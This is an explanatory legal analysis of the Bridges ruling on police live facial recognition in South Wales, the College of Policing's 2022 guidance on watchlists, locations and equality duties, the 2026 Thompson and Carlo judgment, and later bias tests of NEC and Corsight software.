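# The Bridges ruling and the College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition

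## The Cardiff case and what the Court of Appeal decided

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of faces the police are looking for. South Wales Police began a trial of it in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought a claim against the force. On 11 August 2020, in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), known as *Bridges*, three Court of Appeal judges held that the force's use of LFR was unlawful. The barrister Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

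The ruling matters outside South Wales because any force in the country could have had the same gaps, and national guidance could fill them. The judges objected to a lack of rules about whom the police could look for and where, and to failings in how the force had assessed the risks, but not to the cameras or the software in principle. The College of Policing, the professional body for police officers in England and Wales, sets standards for their work. Its *Using APP and guidelines* (2013) describes Authorised Professional Practice (APP) as official guidance that officers should take into account but need not follow in every case. In March 2022 the College published an APP on LFR, and its announcement, *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022), said that this addressed the issues in the judgment.

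### How the technology works

The judges divided the process into six stages.

1. The police compile a watchlist, the set of face images for a deployment, and the software expresses the features of each face as numbers.
2. A camera films people as they walk through its field of view.
3. The software detects the human faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. It extracts the features of each face into a biometric template, a set of measurements unique to that image.
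5. It compares the template with those of the faces on the watchlist.
6. It produces a similarity score for each comparison. The higher the score, the likelier it is that the two images show the same person, and a score above a fixed threshold sets off an alert.

Lowering the threshold produces more false alerts, in which the person scanned is not the person on the watchlist, while raising it makes the software miss more people who are on the list. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let the user change it. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the judgment under appeal, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) noted that users commonly aim for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. If that rate is a share of all the faces scanned, a crowd of 20,000 would produce about 20 false alerts at 0.1%, two at 0.01% and most likely none at 0.001%.

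When the system in South Wales raised an alert, a police officer compared the two images. If they seemed to match, the officer could notify colleagues nearby, who might speak to the person, search them or make an arrest. If there was no alert, the system deleted the face and its template immediately, and no officer saw either. The force kept the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

### The trial and the two deployments

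South Wales Police led the testing of LFR for the police nationally, with Home Office funding. Between May 2017 and April 2019 it deployed the system about 50 times at large public events, including rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. It aimed to scan as many people as it could. The system could handle 50 faces a second, and it scanned about 21,500 at one rugby match in November 2017. The trial may have scanned 500,000 faces in total, though some people will have passed the cameras more than once. The police had no interest in the overwhelming majority of the people scanned.

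Bridges challenged both the force's continuing use of LFR and two particular deployments. On 21 December 2017 officers parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. The three watchlists contained 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, who were in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software raised ten alerts. Two were false, and the eight correct ones led to two arrests. Bridges said he had come within about ten feet of the van before he knew LFR was in use.

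The other deployment was on 27 March 2018 at the Motorpoint Arena, which was hosting a defence industry exhibition. Protesters had caused damage there in earlier years and had made two hoax bomb calls. This time one watchlist held people police had arrested at the previous year's event, another held 347 people wanted on warrants, and a third held 161 people suspected of offences ranging from minor to the most serious. The system produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman convicted over a false bomb report the year before. Officers told the event commander that she was there and did nothing more. No one was arrested. Bridges was outside at a protest, 25 to 30 metres from the van and at one point closer.

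Bridges was not on any watchlist, and nobody could check whether the cameras had filmed him because the force had long since deleted the footage. For practical reasons, the force accepted that the cameras had filmed him. The case could then focus on what the police owe a passer-by in whom they have no interest.

### Article 8 and the 2019 judgment

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to private life. Courts first ask whether a public authority has interfered with that right. If it has, they ask whether the interference was "in accordance with the law", which means that it must rest on published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. An interference that fails this test is a breach, however mild or useful it was. If it passes, courts ask whether it was proportionate. They consider whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally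 connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

Haddon-Cave and Swift, sitting as the Divisional Court, heard the claim first and dismissed all of it in September 2019. They did find that holding a person's facial template, even for a moment, interfered with the right to respect for private life. The police had argued that people in a public street expect cameras, but the judges likened the template to a fingerprint, which identifies its owner precisely even though anyone can see a fingertip.

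The judges sided with the police. They held that officers already had the power to use LFR under the common law, and that three layers of rules governed how they used it: the Data Protection Act 2018, the Home Secretary's Surveillance Camera Code, and the force's own policies. They thought it "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to define the exact circumstances of use. The judges found the use of LFR proportionate because each deployment had been open, short and confined to a small area, and nobody had been wrongfully arrested. Over the whole trial, LFR had led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where existing methods had not found the person. They also rejected the claims under data protection and equality law.

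### The five grounds of appeal

Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three.

| Ground | Bridges's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interference with his private life was not in accordance with the law | Succeeded |
| 2 | The Divisional Court misjudged proportionality by leaving out the effect on everyone else the cameras scanned | Failed |
| 3 | The force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of risks to people's rights, did not meet section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Succeeded |
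| 4 | The Divisional Court should have decided whether the force had the policy document that section 42 of the same Act requires | Failed |
| 5 | The force had not met the public sector equality duty, the duty under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination | Succeeded |

The first ground of appeal succeeded because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on watchlists and where the technology was used. The same defect undermined the data protection impact assessment. The equality claim succeeded because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

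The judges did not need to decide ground 2, proportionality, after their decision on ground 1, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. Only the fair balance was still in dispute. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the benefits weighed in that balance should include what the police hoped to gain from a deployment as well as what they did gain. The judges thought this might well be right, and pointed out that it helped the police's case.

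His main complaint was that the Divisional Court had weighed only the effect on Bridges, although the cameras had scanned everyone else who came within range. Squires relied on a Supreme Court judgment in which Lady Hale wrote of the impact on the appellant "and others in her position". Counsel for the police replied that she had referred to a single person earlier in the same paragraph. The judges declined to decide a human rights question on whether she had used the singular or the plural.

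The judges rejected the argument partly because Bridges had framed his claim around the police's use of LFR against him on two occasions and the risk that they would do so again. They accepted that if he had challenged a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it might well have been appropriate to weigh the effect on everyone it touched. But they held that the argument would fail in any event, because the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and an effect of very little weight does not become weightier because other people experience it too. They said that assessing proportionality calls for judgement and "is not a question of simple multiplication."

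The judges' weighing of LFR's benefits against its intrusion on privacy is the most contestable part of the ruling. Tomlinson objected that new surveillance technology may intrude only slightly on one person, while the real issue is the intrusion on large groups or even the whole population. He was criticising the judges' refusal to consider hypothetical uses, such as linking LFR to the country's CCTV network, but the objection applies equally here. The balance does look uneven, because the arrests in Queen Street came from scanning a whole crowd and the judges weighed them against the intrusion on one member of it. In their defence, Article 8 rights belong to individuals, and a trivial intrusion is no worse for the person who suffers it because thousands of others suffer the same. The disagreement is over whether scanning a population is a harm in itself, beyond what it does to each person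 in it.

Holgate and Farbey (2026) treated this reasoning as relevant in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, when they upheld the LFR policy of London's Metropolitan Police. The claimants were challenging a general policy, the situation in which the Court of Appeal in 2020 had thought a wider count of the people affected might be appropriate, and they had not argued proportionality.

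Ground 4 failed for a narrower reason. Facial templates count as sensitive data, and a force that relies on strict necessity to process them must have an "appropriate policy document" in place. South Wales Police had one, dated November 2018. The Divisional Court doubted whether it was detailed enough but left the force to improve it once the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had issued guidance. Bridges argued that the court had a duty to decide whether the document was adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed and did not decide the point either. Both of the deployments he complained about took place before the 2018 Act came into force, so the document could matter only for future use, and the law requires forces to keep such documents under review. The Commissioner thought that this one met the standard, if barely. She published her guidance in November 2019, and the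 force revised the document in light of it.

### The declaration

Both sides agreed that a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position, was the only remedy the case required. They could not agree on its wording, and the judges chose the version that the police had proposed. It has three parts:

- The force's use of LFR on the two dates, and its continuing use, engaged Article 8 and was not in accordance with the law.
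- As a consequence, the DPIA for the continuing use did not comply with section 64 of the Data Protection Act.
- The force did not comply with the public sector equality duty, either before or during its use of LFR on the two dates and since.

Holgate and Farbey later wrote that the appeal judges had agreed there was no violation of Bridges's Article 8 rights. That can be true only of proportionality because, as Holgate and Farbey explained earlier in their judgment, a measure that fails the test of law violates whichever Convention right it interferes with.

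The judges did not ban LFR. By the time of the appeal, the parties agreed that the police had the power to use it, and the declaration did not affect that power. The judges also declined to draft the missing policies, and said they did not want to be unduly prescriptive about what new ones should contain. The campaign group Liberty, which had supported Bridges, claimed a major victory, while Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called it a narrow one. The force did not try to appeal. Its chief constable told Professional Security, a trade publication, that the judgment "helpfully points to a limited number of policy areas" in need of attention.

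## Who can be put on a watchlist and where cameras can be used

On Ground 1, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the rules for LFR in South Wales were clear enough to count as law under Article 8. The parties agreed that people must be able to foresee how such rules will affect them, but that the rules need not be in a statute. The court accepted that a force's own policy can qualify, and cited a case in which the European Court of Human Rights had approved a high-security hospital's local policy on secluding patients. The judges found it "a little curious" that the Divisional Court had talked of reconsidering the question in future. They wrote that an interference is either in accordance with the law or not, even if the police are still trialling the technology.

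### Between a photograph and a DNA sample

The more the police intrude, the more precise the rules must be. Both sides accepted this principle but disagreed about how intrusive LFR was. The force compared it to taking photographs or running CCTV, while Bridges compared it to keeping fingerprints and DNA.

The judges placed live facial recognition on a scale between two earlier cases. In *S v United Kingdom*, the police had indefinitely kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted. In *Catt*, they had kept database notes on a peace campaigner's attendance at public demonstrations and, at one time, a photograph of him.

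The judges gave four reasons for treating LFR as more serious than photography. The technology was new, it processed images of large numbers of people of no interest to the police, data protection law classed the data as sensitive, and the software handled the data automatically. But the police did not need to bug anyone or take a bodily sample to get the data.

The scale shows that LFR needs tighter rules than an ordinary camera, but not how tight they should be. As Holgate and Farbey pointed out, the European Court decided both cases on proportionality and never ruled on whether the law behind either database was clear enough. The Court of Appeal decided Bridges in 2020 on the basis of how little the South Wales rules excluded.

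### Who can go on a watchlist

The Court of Appeal examined whether any of the three layers of rules that had satisfied the Divisional Court settled who could be put on a watchlist. The Data Protection Act in substance required only that LFR be used for a proper law enforcement purpose and be necessary to achieve it. Under the Surveillance Camera Code, operators were to have a clear policy on whose details they held for matching, but they could decide what that policy said.

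The force's own privacy impact assessment listed four categories of people who could be put on a watchlist: people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted that the first three were objective. The last could cover anyone of interest to the police, so it left individual officers to decide who went on the list. A later assessment omitted this category, which made the force's position less clear. Under the force's operating procedure, officers were to consider the size of the list, the quality and origin of the images and the "rationale for inclusion", but these factors did not determine who could be on the list.

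The APP's answer is in the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), which names six groups whose images may be suitable:

- people wanted by the courts;
- people suspected of an offence, including one they may be committing or about to commit;
- people whose presence at the location would breach bail conditions, a court order or another restriction;
- missing people at increased risk of harm;
- people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others;
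- victims, people reasonably suspected of having important information for an investigation, and close associates of certain people in the other groups.

The College's list is much more specific than "where intelligence is required", but its categories are only examples. The College tells forces to keep to the categories in their own policies, "such as those set out below", so each force must decide exactly which categories to allow. The suspects category has no minimum level of seriousness. The College marks this category "see below" but then explains only the categories for missing people, risk of harm, and victims, witnesses and associates. Harm can include financial harm and risks to national security, although officers must explain why they need LFR to manage the risk.

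A watchlist should be specific to an operation or a defined policing objective, be based on intelligence and not be excessive for its purpose. Officers should review it before each deployment to check that every image is necessary and proportionate. The police must hold each image lawfully and record its source. They should take all reasonable steps to ensure that it shows the right person and is the most recent or suitable one available, since faces change with age. They should load the images no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts. Images from outside the police, such as those from companies or private individuals, need specific approval from the authorising officer, the senior officer who decides whether a deployment goes ahead.

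The College asks for particular care with children and with people whose disability may affect the software's performance. Officers must document whether a watchlist includes anyone believed to be under 18 or under 13. Studies have found that the software is more likely to miss young children and to confuse them with one another, so officers should take legal and technical advice before seeking approval to look for a child under 13.

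### Where cameras can go, and who decides

The force's barrister could point to almost nothing that governed where LFR could be used. The closest was a passage in the data protection assessment stating that the force had used LFR at "all event types", from large music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described what the force had done without setting out what it was allowed to do. Even read as a rule, it had no apparent limits. They noted that the force had not required, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the location. A fairly senior officer, known as a Silver Commander, would usually make the decision, but that did not make up for the missing criteria.

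The College of Policing turned the judges' example into a rule. Its *Live facial recognition*, the main page of the APP, requires officers to have reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be at the location when the cameras are running. Officers must record their reasons in a way that an objective outsider could understand. The choice of location therefore depends on the watchlist, as the judges had suggested it often would once the police had settled who could be on it.

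The phrase "one or more" weakens the test for where cameras can be used. For a watchlist with one name, officers need information about that person's movements. But with thousands of names, they could reasonably expect somebody on the list to pass through almost any busy street in a large city. The test therefore becomes easier to meet as the watchlist grows, so its strength depends on the College's separate rule against excessive lists.

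The authorising officer must be at least a superintendent and give approval in writing. An inspector can approve an urgent deployment, for instance when there is an imminent threat to life, but must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then decides whether it continues. The College also wants different people to oversee LFR across the force, authorise a deployment and run it on the ground.

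The College of Policing's *Where* (2022) lists hospitals, places of worship, legal advice centres, polling stations, schools, care homes and demonstrations as examples of locations that need more thought. LFR is not banned at any of them, but the authorising officer must ask whether the police could achieve the same aim elsewhere. If not, the officer must look for ways to reduce the intrusion and weigh the remaining intrusion against the likely benefits. At every location, signs should give people enough warning to avoid the cameras.

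### Deletion

The judges approved of the South Wales system's immediate and automatic deletion of unmatched faces, which they called "crucial". They hoped that policies would require this deletion instead of merely describing it.

The College of Policing tells forces to commit in their policies to deleting unmatched templates automatically, either instantly or almost instantly. It is less strict about false alerts than South Wales Police was. That force deleted images from alerts within 24 hours, though it kept its match reports for 31 days. The College lets forces keep false alerts for up to 31 days, partly to give people time to ask for their data.

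The College of Policing does not appear to have changed the substance of its watchlist and location pages since 2022. The watchlist page carried no revision date in July 2026. The location page shows an update in July 2023, and the College's change log records an edit there that replaced "Her Majesty" with "His Majesty". The wording on the location test, authorisation and deletion is the same as on the main page in May 2024.

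### The Queen Street watchlists under the APP

The three watchlists from Queen Street in December 2017 show what difference the APP would make.

A person suspected of a serious crime clearly belongs to a permitted category. If officers ran a watchlist with only that person on it, they would need grounds to suspect that the person would be in Queen Street that day.

The 382 people wanted on warrants also belong to a permitted category. Officers would have to check that each warrant still justified including the person and that each photograph was good and recent enough.

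The force's list of 536 suspects included, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in its area. Each fits the suspects category, which covers any offence. The difficulty is how the force compiled the list, because officers would have to connect it to a defined objective and show that including each suspect was necessary and proportionate. A list of everyone under suspicion, whatever the offence, looks like the opposite of a list chosen this way. But the College sets no maximum size, so a force that could justify all 536 names could use them all.

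The location test would probably not have stopped the deployment. The lists had 919 people on them, and the deployment was on a busy shopping street four days before Christmas, so officers could easily have suspected that at least one listed person would walk past. The eight correct alerts suggest that this suspicion would have been right.

The judges' reasoning would not have ruled out the largest list either. They had accepted suspicion of an offence as an objective criterion, and a clear criterion can still cover a great many people.

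### Objections to the categories

Critics of the APP concentrated on its last category. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that the policy "specifically allows innocent people to be put on facial recognition watchlists", The Independent reported. She called this mission creep. Emmanuelle Andrews of Liberty argued that only a ban would be safe. *‘Clear and comprehensive’ guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns* (Jacques, 2022) reports that Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the plan to look for potential witnesses a "somewhat sinister development". The praise in the title came from Rob Watts, the chief executive of a facial recognition company.

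The College of Policing defends the category in the APP. It acknowledges that these people are not suspected of any crime, and that victims and witnesses may have chosen not to come forward. It therefore sets a high threshold and expects forces to use the category only by exception, with specific intelligence and written reasons. It gives three examples. One is a victim under continuing threat whom the police cannot find in time by less intrusive means. Another is a group of bystanders whose faces appear in the only footage of a gang knife attack, which does not show the attackers' faces. The third is an associate who uses public phone boxes to call someone wanted for a serious sexual assault. The College also notes that an earlier Surveillance Camera Commissioner recognised the need to look for such people.

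Carlo's description is accurate, and the College does not deny it. It is less clear whether the category would fail the test in *Bridges*. Like the old "where intelligence is required" category, it covers people the police are looking for because of what they might know. But an officer now has to show reasonable grounds, explain why the information matters and persuade a superintendent. These requirements make an arbitrary choice less likely, but they do not address the objection that the police should not look for witnesses in this way at all.

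### *Thompson and Carlo*: the Metropolitan Police's policy

In 2026 the High Court had to decide whether rules that leave the police a great deal of choice could still be clear enough to count as law. Carlo brought the case with Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with a group that patrols London's streets to keep young people out of trouble.

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system matched Thompson's face with his brother's. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injury. Holgate and Farbey recorded that officers doubted they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually proved who he was with a photograph of his passport on his phone.

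The judges did not rule on that stop. After Thompson and Carlo sued, the Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and published a new one in September 2024. The claimants settled their challenge to the old policy, with a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one instead. The new policy allows LFR in only three situations, which the Met calls use cases.

| Use case | Whom the Met may look for | Where |
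|---|---|---|
| A: crime hotspots and missing person hotspots | At crime hotspots, suspects and people under court orders linked to the main local types of offence, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under public protection arrangements; at the others, missing people | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres |
| B: protecting critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions and people banned from the area | The site and about 300 metres around it, or near its transport links |
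| C: specific intelligence about a person's whereabouts | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime | Where the person is likely to be |

The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, focused on crime hotspots. The Met defines a hotspot as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the policing district. In practice, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres wide. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons.

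An area qualifies as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter on either measure, so if the areas are of equal size, between a quarter and half of a district could be hotspots. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, estimated that hotspots covered 47% of London and the zones around them another 38%, a total of 85%. The Met replied that this included back gardens and the Thames, and that the hotspots where police could actually deploy LFR covered only 7.6% of London. Utley then counted only roads and paths and arrived at 62%. The judges refused to admit his reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They added that the claimants had never challenged the choice of the top quarter.

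Officers can identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence "and/or operational experience". Squires argued that "operational experience" was too vague and subjective. The judges held that it meant the Met's collective knowledge of policing London, applied to a specific question about crime rates. They contrasted it with *Gillan*, in which the European Court had condemned a stop and search power that an officer could use on a hunch. The judges' reading of the policy is fair, but "and/or" seems to let officers rely on experience alone, and it is hard to see how anyone could place an area in the top quarter for crime without data.

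Squires complained that the Met could look in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges replied that two of the five categories of people the Met could look for at crime hotspots depended on the main types of offence there. The Met conceded that the other three had no link to the location. For those, the judges relied on the limits on why the Met could use LFR and on the requirement that each deployment be proportionate. They also reasoned that adding names to an already justified list made no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by.

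That last point is hard to reconcile with figures in the same judgment. In tests at a threshold of 0.6, a watchlist of 1,000 people produced a false match for about one passer-by in 60,000, and a watchlist of 10,000 for about one in 6,000. The Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025, about 17 times as many as in Queen Street. The Met had raised the threshold to 0.64 by then, and it recorded only 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. But longer lists put more innocent people at risk of what happened to Thompson.

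The claimants also pointed out that watchlists at different locations were exactly the same size, which suggested that the Met was reusing them. The judges accepted that it might be, but said that this concerned how officers applied the policy, while the claim was about the policy itself. Reusing lists without reviewing them would be hard to reconcile with the College's rule that officers review each list before every deployment.

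Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They distinguished *Bridges* because South Wales Police had no clear criteria for whom it could look for and none at all for where, while the Met had detailed rules on both, and officers had to satisfy both sets. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had intervened, did not persuade them that LFR had become significantly more intrusive since 2020. They also noted that Squires had not named any specific missing safeguard, unlike in *Bridges*.

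The claimants' underlying problem was that they challenged the breadth of the Met's powers using a test designed to prevent arbitrary use. The judges quoted Lord Sumption's view in an earlier Supreme Court case, *Gallagher*, that how much discretion is too much is a question of proportionality. The claimants had chosen not to argue proportionality, so the judges did not decide it. Page (2026) concluded in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing had left significant questions unanswered.

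The judges tested the Met's own policy, not the APP. That policy is narrower in places. It allows the Met to look for some victims of serious crime but has no category for witnesses or close associates, so the ruling does not settle whether the part of the APP that Carlo and Sampson criticised in 2022 is lawful.

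## The data protection assessment and the equality duty

The gaps in the rules on watchlists and locations also determined the outcome of ground 3, which concerned the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the police to carry out a DPIA before they handle personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must assess those risks and set out how they plan to address them. The Divisional Court had said that a force breaches section 64 if its approach to the DPIA has a "demonstrably false" basis or is clearly lacking.

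### Why the DPIA failed

Squires argued this ground only in writing. He said that the DPIA overlooked the data and Article 8 rights of people who were not on a watchlist, and the risks to freedom of expression and assembly. Gerry Facenna, for the Information Commissioner, added that it did not address the indiscriminate collection of faces, racial and gender bias, or the risk that a false alert would lead the police to stop an innocent person and keep their data for longer.

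The Court of Appeal rejected some of these criticisms of the DPIA. The assessment had said that Article 8 was relevant and that people might find the technology intrusive. It also plainly covered the public at large, because it said the force meant to process as many people as possible. The judges held that the points about protest, false alerts and bias fell outside the appeal, because Bridges had limited this ground to two errors of law.

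Bridges still won on this ground, because the force's data protection impact assessment assumed that its use of live facial recognition would comply with Article 8. The judges had just held under ground 1 that it did not. They said the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had failed to assess the risks created by officers' wide discretion, or to plan any measures against them.

This result was harsh on the force, since two High Court judges had made the same mistake about Article 8. It also means a thorough DPIA cannot make up for a vague policy. A force has to decide who can go on a watchlist and where it can use LFR, and then assess the risks that remain. The ruling does not decide how fully a DPIA must cover protest, false alerts or bias. But forces would be unwise to leave them out, because section 64 covers risks to people's rights and freedoms generally, and the judges did not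 exclude these.

### What the equality duty requires

Ground 5 concerned the public sector equality duty, which the force itself had failed to meet. Bridges claimed that the force had never found out whether the software discriminated by race or sex, without claiming that it did.

The duty governs how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides. The body must consider equality with rigour and an open mind, both before it adopts a policy and afterwards, and it cannot delegate the task. If it lacks relevant information, it must take reasonable steps to get it. It can then decide how much weight to give what it has learned. The judges traced the duty to the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which found institutional racism in the police. They said public concern about relations between the police and ethnic minorities had not diminished since.

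South Wales Police wrote only one equality assessment, in April 2017. The Divisional Court thought this was enough because nothing suggested the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss. It also rejected the idea that a trial required less assessment, saying that a trial was, if anything, when the force most needed the information.

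The Divisional Court had also relied on the officer who checked each alert before anyone acted on it. The appeal judges held that this check did not discharge the duty because the duty concerns the process of making policy, people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and the force could not learn from the check whether the software was biased.

Finally, the force did not know how the manufacturer, NEC, had trained the software. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that an unbalanced set of training faces could produce more errors for some groups. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide ethnic mix, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The judges did not decide who was right. They accepted that the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did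 not excuse the force from its own duty.

The judges noted that the force had not tried to check for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". That wording allows a force to have somebody independent measure the software's errors even if the supplier keeps the training data secret for commercial reasons, but the force must still consider the results itself.

### What the force's alert figures could not show

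Dominic Edgell, a South Wales Police officer, had reviewed deployments between June 2017 and June 2018 and reported that he had seen no bias. The system had produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were true and 208 false. For women, 84 of 102 alerts were false (82%), compared with 124 of 188 for men (66%). White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the true ones.

The share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted men and wanted women walk past, so the gap between men and women may not be evidence of bias. Some of the false alerts for women also involved just two people on the watchlists, whose generic features made them easy to match.

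The figures on race are no more informative, though they look reassuring, because Edgell did not know how many people of each ethnicity had passed the cameras. The following example uses hypothetical crowds with the force's own false alerts, about 205 for white people and three for everyone else.

| Hypothetical crowd | False alert rate, white people | False alert rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
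| 99,000 white people and 1,000 others | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 95,000 white people and 5,000 others | 0.22% | 0.06% |

In the first crowd, people who are not white are about one and a half times as likely as white people to set off a false alert. In the second, white people are more than three times as likely to set one off. Both crowds are consistent with the same 208 alerts, and the force could not have worked out which was closer to the real crowd because the system deleted unmatched faces. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested".

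### What the College of Policing asks forces to do

The DPIA failed only because of the gaps in the rules, so the APP's watchlist and location rules are also the College's main answer to ground 3. Each force still needs its own assessments. For example, Devon and Cornwall Police's *Live Facial Recognition Equality Impact Assessment report* covers potential harm to particular groups, ways to reduce it and plans to monitor it, and is meant to be read alongside the DPIA.

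On ground 5, the College of Policing wants each force's policy to set out how the force will deal with any differences in the software's performance between demographic groups. These measures must reflect how the force's own system performs and how the force uses it, so a force following the guidance cannot rely on tests of someone else's software.

The College also warns that if published tests show the software is worse at recognising a particular group, criminals may exploit or coerce members of that group to avoid detection. Forces should assess this risk, but it also weakens the case for publishing the results.

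When a force buys software, it should look into how accurate the algorithm is likely to be. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* treats the large-scale tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a starting point. To measure how often the system recognises people on a watchlist, a force has to put volunteers, such as its own staff, on a test list and have them walk past the cameras. The College tells forces not to focus too much on raising this figure, because this can also increase false alerts.

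The APP suggests that false alerts should be fewer than one in 1,000 in most deployments, a limit South Wales Police had already set itself during its trial. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the rate as a share of everyone who passes the cameras. This avoids the main flaw in Edgell's figures, but a single rate for the whole crowd can hide a much higher rate for a small group within it.

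### The 2023 test of the NEC software

The first thorough test of the police's NEC software came three years after the ruling. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results.

Because the age, sex and ethnicity of people in the crowd were unknown, NPL sent in about 400 volunteers whose details it knew. The volunteers, who included actors and police cadets, mixed with the public at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022, and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total. NPL later ran the video against 178,000 police photographs, divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. This list was far longer than any the police used,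 so it produced enough errors to compare.

| Threshold | Volunteers on the list whom the software recognised | False alert rate with 178,000 photographs | Asian, Black and white volunteers with false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22, 3 |

Twenty-two of the 33 people with false alerts at a threshold of 0.56 were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain it. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, the difference was not statistically significant. Mansfield judged the software equitable at those settings and recommended a threshold of at least 0.60.

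That verdict is reasonable as guidance on how the police should set the system, because a high threshold leaves few false alerts for anyone. It does not show that the software works equally well on all faces. There were so few errors at 0.60 that the test had little chance of detecting a difference between groups. None of the volunteers with false alerts at that threshold was white, though white volunteers made 45% of the walks.

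The software also recognised 83% of Black women on the list and 90% of everyone else on it at a threshold of 0.60, after NPL had adjusted its face detection. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The software did significantly worse with people aged 20 or under, but many of them had attended on the most crowded day, when taller people could block the cameras' view of them.

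### Essex Police and the tests of 2025 and 2026

Essex Police used software made by the Israeli company Corsight. In its equality assessment, the force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even between groups. That figure came from NPL's test of different software, made by NEC, as Computer Weekly reported. Big Brother Watch obtained the assessment and argued that the force had probably breached the equality duty.

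That argument looks strong because a score of 0.6 in one company's software may mean nothing in another's, and the duty applies before a force starts to use a system. But no judge has ruled on the Essex assessment, and the court did not decide *Thompson and Carlo* on the equality duty.

Essex Police later tested its own system. Between January and June 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors walking past the cameras. At the threshold then in use (55 on Corsight's scale), the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It very rarely picked out the wrong person. But it was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black people than people of other ethnicities.

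In Essex, Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught than white people on it. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told Computer Weekly that this warranted further investigation (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). The problem differs from the one in *Bridges*, where the worry was that innocent people from ethnic minorities would set off more false alerts.

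The second test gave a more favourable result. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran the 2022 videos through the Corsight software. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list, ranging from 94% of Black men to 86% of white men, and the differences between ethnic groups were not significant. NPL's conditions may explain some of the gap between 89% and 50.7%. Its watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the videos, whereas police photographs can be years old. It had also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, but passers-by may do so.

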